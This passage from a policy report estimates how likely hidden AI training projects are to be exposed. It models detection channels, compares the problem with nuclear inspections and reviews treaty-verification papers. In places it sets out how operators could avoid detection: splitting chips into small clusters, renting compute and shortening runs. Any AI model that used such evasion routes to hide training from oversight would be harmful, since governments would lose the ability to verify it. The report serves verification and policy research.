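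No international body has the authority to inspect AI data centers. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors could visit data centers, chip factories and developers, but these visits all need the suspected country's consent. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could count a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make it harder for one government to act on a mistake.

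Without such a treaty, a government that suspects a foreign state project, kind (d), has to rely mostly on its own intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues note that other countries find evidence from intelligence agencies hard to verify. For the aluminum tubes, the IAEA could at least visit the factory and count the rockets.

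## Estimating the chance that a hidden project is caught

An investigator needs only one channel to work, so several weak channels can together give a good chance of exposing a hidden project, provided the project lasts long enough.

### Adding the channels together

Suppose a channel exposes a given kind of project at a steady rate of λ₁ a year. The chance that it finds nothing for t years is exp(−λ₁t). If the channels work independently, the chance that all of them find nothing is the product of these terms, so the rates simply add:

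λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

chance of exposure within t years = 1 − exp(−λt)

The leak formula for insiders is the special case with one channel, whose rate is N × p. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) use a formula of the same form for the chance that at least one nuclear weapons program goes undetected in a decade. They warn that such events are not truly independent.

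With illustrative yearly rates of 0.2 for insiders, 0.15 for purchase records, 0.1 for permits and satellite images, and 0.05 for everything else, λ is 0.5 and the average wait before detection is two years. Nobody has measured these rates, and the true ones could be very different. For a team of 500, the insider rate would be 0.002 at Grimes's lowest estimate, but about 0.6 if its members talked to reporters as often as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI seem to.

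The table shows the chance that a project is exposed before training ends, for several values of λ. The 29 and 290 days are how long 10,000 H100-equivalents would take to pass the EU and American thresholds, respectively.

| λ per year | 29-day run on rented computers | 290-day run on rented computers | 131 days of building, then a 29-day run | Two years of building, then a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
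| 0.1 | 0.8% | 8% | 4% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 33% | 20% | 65% |
| 1 | 8% | 55% | 35% | 88% |
| 2 | 15% | 80% | 58% | 98% |

Most of the chance of discovery comes from the construction period. At λ = 0.5, there is a 63 percent chance that someone discovers a two-year construction project before training starts, and the training run adds less than two percentage points. If construction takes only 131 days, as Epoch AI's dates imply for Colossus 1 in Memphis, the total chance of discovery drops to 20 percent.

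The rate is probably also higher during construction than afterwards. Teague and colleagues, for example, expect an underwater data center to be much harder to detect once it is finished. To allow for this, we can multiply each stage's rate by its length and add the results before using the formula. With a rate of 0.8 per year during two years of construction and 0.2 per year during a 29-day run, the chance of exposure is about 80 percent.

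A run on rented computers gives no such warning. For an even chance of discovering a 29-day run before it ends, λ would have to be about 8.7, or one discovery every six weeks on average. Leaks and lucky finds are unlikely to come that often, so someone would have to search deliberately. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests looking for chip rentals in financial records and running sting operations against chip owners willing to rent to secret projects. If cloud companies had to report very large customers, the reports would arrive on a fixed schedule.

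### When the rates don't add

Adding the rates counts some discoveries more than once if the channels share a source. Suppose a reporter, a regulator and a satellite analyst would each expose a given hidden project at a rate of 0.3 a year. The sum is 0.9, which gives a 59 percent chance of exposure within a year. But if 0.2 of each rate comes from employees who tip off all three, the true total is 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the chance is only 39 percent. The satellite analyst is still useful in those shared cases, because an image can confirm what an employee said.

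Channels can also fail together, because a state that vets its staff carefully is probably careful about its purchases and buildings too. If half of all operators are careless (λ = 0.9) and half are careful (λ = 0.1), the average is still 0.5, but investigators would catch only 52 percent of projects with two years of construction and a 29-day run, instead of the 65 percent they would catch if every operator had λ = 0.5. About four in five careful operators would escape.

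Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will pick the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. Better satellite images make a secret site easier to detect, for example, but they don't help detect secret training at a known site.

Finally, a discovery matters only if someone acts on it. The Karolinska Institute had the complaint from its four doctors for 17 months before the documentary. If half of all tips are never acted on, the effective detection rate is half as high.

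The formula also shows how much to conclude from silence. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance that a hidden project exists, and then hears nothing for two years, should lower that estimate to about 8 percent if λ is 0.5, but only to 17 percent if λ is 0.1.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

Nuclear inspections provide a real record of searches for hidden projects. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews about fifty years of them. (Mauricio Baker also led the 2025 study by Baker and colleagues.)

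Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. They declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors count, measure and sample it. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of noticing if some goes missing. This part of the system has worked well, and Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from an inspected facility.

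Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria wanted a bomb and built secret facilities while inspectors were visiting their declared sites, and the inspectors did not notice. Part of Iraq's program was in buildings next to declared facilities, but it came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors had little authority to look outside declared sites. The treaty's negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret sites, and that most countries lacked the skills to build everything they needed.

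Yet these programs all ended before they produced a weapon, because someone discovered them or the government gave up. It probably helped that a bomb takes a long time to build. Even at an exposure rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of exposure within ten years is 86 percent. Discovery did not always stop a program, though. Inspectors found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but diplomacy failed, and the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later acquired nuclear weapons.

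After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA negotiated an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit suspicious places at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors using it found uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system, but hardly any country has tested it by building a secret facility. The system still depends on tips from intelligence agencies, which he considers irreplaceable. The agency is also slow to assess whether a country is free of secret activity. For 2021, it had not finished that assessment for 60 of the 132 countries with both the original and the additional agreement.

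A program that stayed secret would not appear in this record. Baker doubts there are many, because a country with a bomb usually wants its enemies to know, and new governments sometimes reveal their predecessors' programs.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Inspectors who visited only declared data centers would miss undeclared ones, as the early nuclear inspectors did. AI training, like bomb-making, also needs a scarce ingredient, because few companies can make advanced chips. Baker limits his comparison to training that uses thousands of these chips. He thinks countries could manage the main problems of verification if they first developed ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and started with a limited inspection system that they could expand later.

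The biggest difference between hidden nuclear projects and hidden AI projects is time. The IAEA inspects most sites every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, because it wants to notice a theft before anyone could finish a weapon. A cluster of 10,000 chips could pass the EU threshold between two monthly visits. Other countries also had years to notice the secret nuclear sites during construction, but an AI developer can rent a finished data center.

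AI projects also leave weaker physical traces than nuclear ones. Inspectors can find radioactive particles of uranium and plutonium long after the work has stopped, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as any other. Secrecy is also less suspicious, because companies routinely conceal data centers from competitors, while countries rarely have a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility.

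Hidden AI projects may not come to light the way secret nuclear programs eventually did, either. A bomb deters only enemies who know about it, but an AI model that finds weaknesses in foreign computers may be more useful if nobody knows it exists.

### What the verification papers conclude

Four papers on verifying AI treaties assess how well countries could find hidden projects. None of them estimates a probability of detection, so they can't supply a value for λ.

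Wasil and colleagues describe ten detection methods. Governments can use five of them without the suspected country's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five require inspections or special rules for chips. They want a warning to come before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, which is hard to do for a 29-day run. They accept that each method has gaps and hope the others will cover them. This works less well against a careful operator, who will try to evade every method at once.

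*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more pessimistic about finding buildings. Scher and Thiergart think a state that had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. Splitting a 100,000-chip run among 20 such clusters might raise its cost by 30 percent, an increase they think a state would accept.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use features of the chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. In their view, any one layer could verify a treaty by itself if countries fully developed it, but much of the technology does not exist yet.

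Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden sites would fail first, while countries could still track new chips and monitor known sites. Even now, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The papers differ most over satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on them mainly for sites above 10 MW, and Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising. Baker and colleagues treat images only as a supplement because operators can evade them. This caution seems justified because images are better at confirming a site than at finding one. Epoch AI told 404 Media that some sites will be too obscure for it to find, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing.

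The two papers disagree less about size than they appear to. Scher and Thiergart's 5,000-chip clusters are smaller than those Koopmanschap and Barten think can be reliably detected, and both papers favor tracking chips.

Much of the optimism in these papers depends on a treaty that does not exist. Without one, investigators are mostly limited to the five methods that need no consent. Even whistleblower programs would be weaker, because Baker and colleagues' version includes regular meetings between staff and inspectors, which the suspected country would have to allow.

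### Which channels suit which projects

The ratings below are judgments based on the cases in this report. "Strong" means a channel would probably expose a hidden project within months. "Medium" means it has a fair chance of exposing the project, but often too late to stop the first training run. "Weak" means exposure would take luck or a mistake.

| Channel and likely timing | (a) Unannounced model at a known company | (b) Unreported run on rented chips | (c) Private cluster of about 10,000 chips | (d) State project with 100,000 chips or more |
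|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registries and filings; usually at release | Weak: early reports are confidential | Medium: officials can notice a missing notice when sales begin | None: the group has no reason to file | None: a state can exempt itself |
| Chip purchases; months after delivery | None: invoices don't name models | None: the customer buys no chips | Medium: an arrested seller's books may list the buyer | Weak: a state may already have the chips |
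| Cloud companies' records; from the first day, if someone asks | Weak: heavy use is normal | Medium: the records exist, but nobody has to report them | None: the group owns its chips | None: the state controls its own machines |
| Permits, power and satellite images; during construction or later | None: the building is already known | None: images don't show who rents the chips | Medium: the site is near the limit of visibility | Medium: a new site is conspicuous, an existing one is not |
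| Employees and confidants; at any time | Strong: many people know, and some talk | Weak: few know that the notice is missing | Weak: the staff may incriminate themselves | Weak: the state can vet and imprison them |
| Reporters; weeks to years after the start | Strong: they know the company and its staff | Weak: someone must reveal the missing notice | Weak: sellers are easier to find than users | Weak: censorship may block sources |
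| Effects on outsiders; once the model can act | Medium: it depends on internet access | Medium: the cloud company can identify the customer | Weak: victims may not be able to trace the machines | Weak: a closed network leaves no outside traces |

The two strong ratings in column (a) are not independent, because many of the reporters' stories start with employees. Both could be stronger for a more important model. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about companies that might secretly use AI to automate AI research, notes that the risk of leaks grows with the size of the breakthrough and the number of people who know of it. Scher and colleagues add that people inside a secret project may fear the technology, which would give them a reason to report the project.

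For kind (b), a legal duty to report large customers could turn the cloud companies' rating from medium to strong without any new technology.

The table leaves out intelligence agencies because outsiders can't judge how much these agencies detect. They may offer the best chance of detecting kind (d), as their tips did for nuclear sites, but an agency may keep its findings secret.

### Falling compute needs

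All these estimates fall over time for a model of fixed ability, because training methods become about three times as efficient each year and an operator can use this gain to finish sooner. With the same 10,000 chips, a 290-day run would take 97 days a year later and 32 days the year after that. At λ = 0.5, the chance of exposure during the run would fall from 33 percent to 12 percent, and then to 4 percent.

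After two years, the operator could instead keep the run at 290 days and use about 1,100 chips. λ itself would then fall, because the operator would make fewer purchases and could use a less conspicuous building. AI may also replace some of the staff who could leak.

A stricter rule can therefore be harder to enforce. Of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and two would set the limit at 10²⁷. A cluster of 10,000 chips could pass the lower limit in about three days, with a 0.4 percent chance of exposure during the run at λ = 0.5. It would need almost eight years to pass the higher one, with a 98 percent chance of exposure. A lower limit covers more of the dangerous models, but it makes finding the chips before anyone uses them more important.

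Leading developers benefit from better training methods too, and have far more chips. A small hidden cluster might match today's best models in a few years and still be well behind the frontier. Detection could therefore remain useful against someone trying to take the lead, while failing against someone who needs only a particular dangerous ability. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can keep such an ability out of reach forever. They see it as a way to give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before others can build such models.

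Allison and Herzog simulated a similar race between concealment and detection for nuclear weapons. When the technology that helps proliferators initially doubled every three years, early investment in better detection almost eliminated undetected programs over a decade. When it initially doubled every seven months, the same investment reduced the expected number of undetected programs only from 0.40 to 0.39. They chose many of these inputs for plausibility, so the exact results mean little. But training efficiency that triples every year doubles about every eight months, which is close to the case in which better detection hardly helped.
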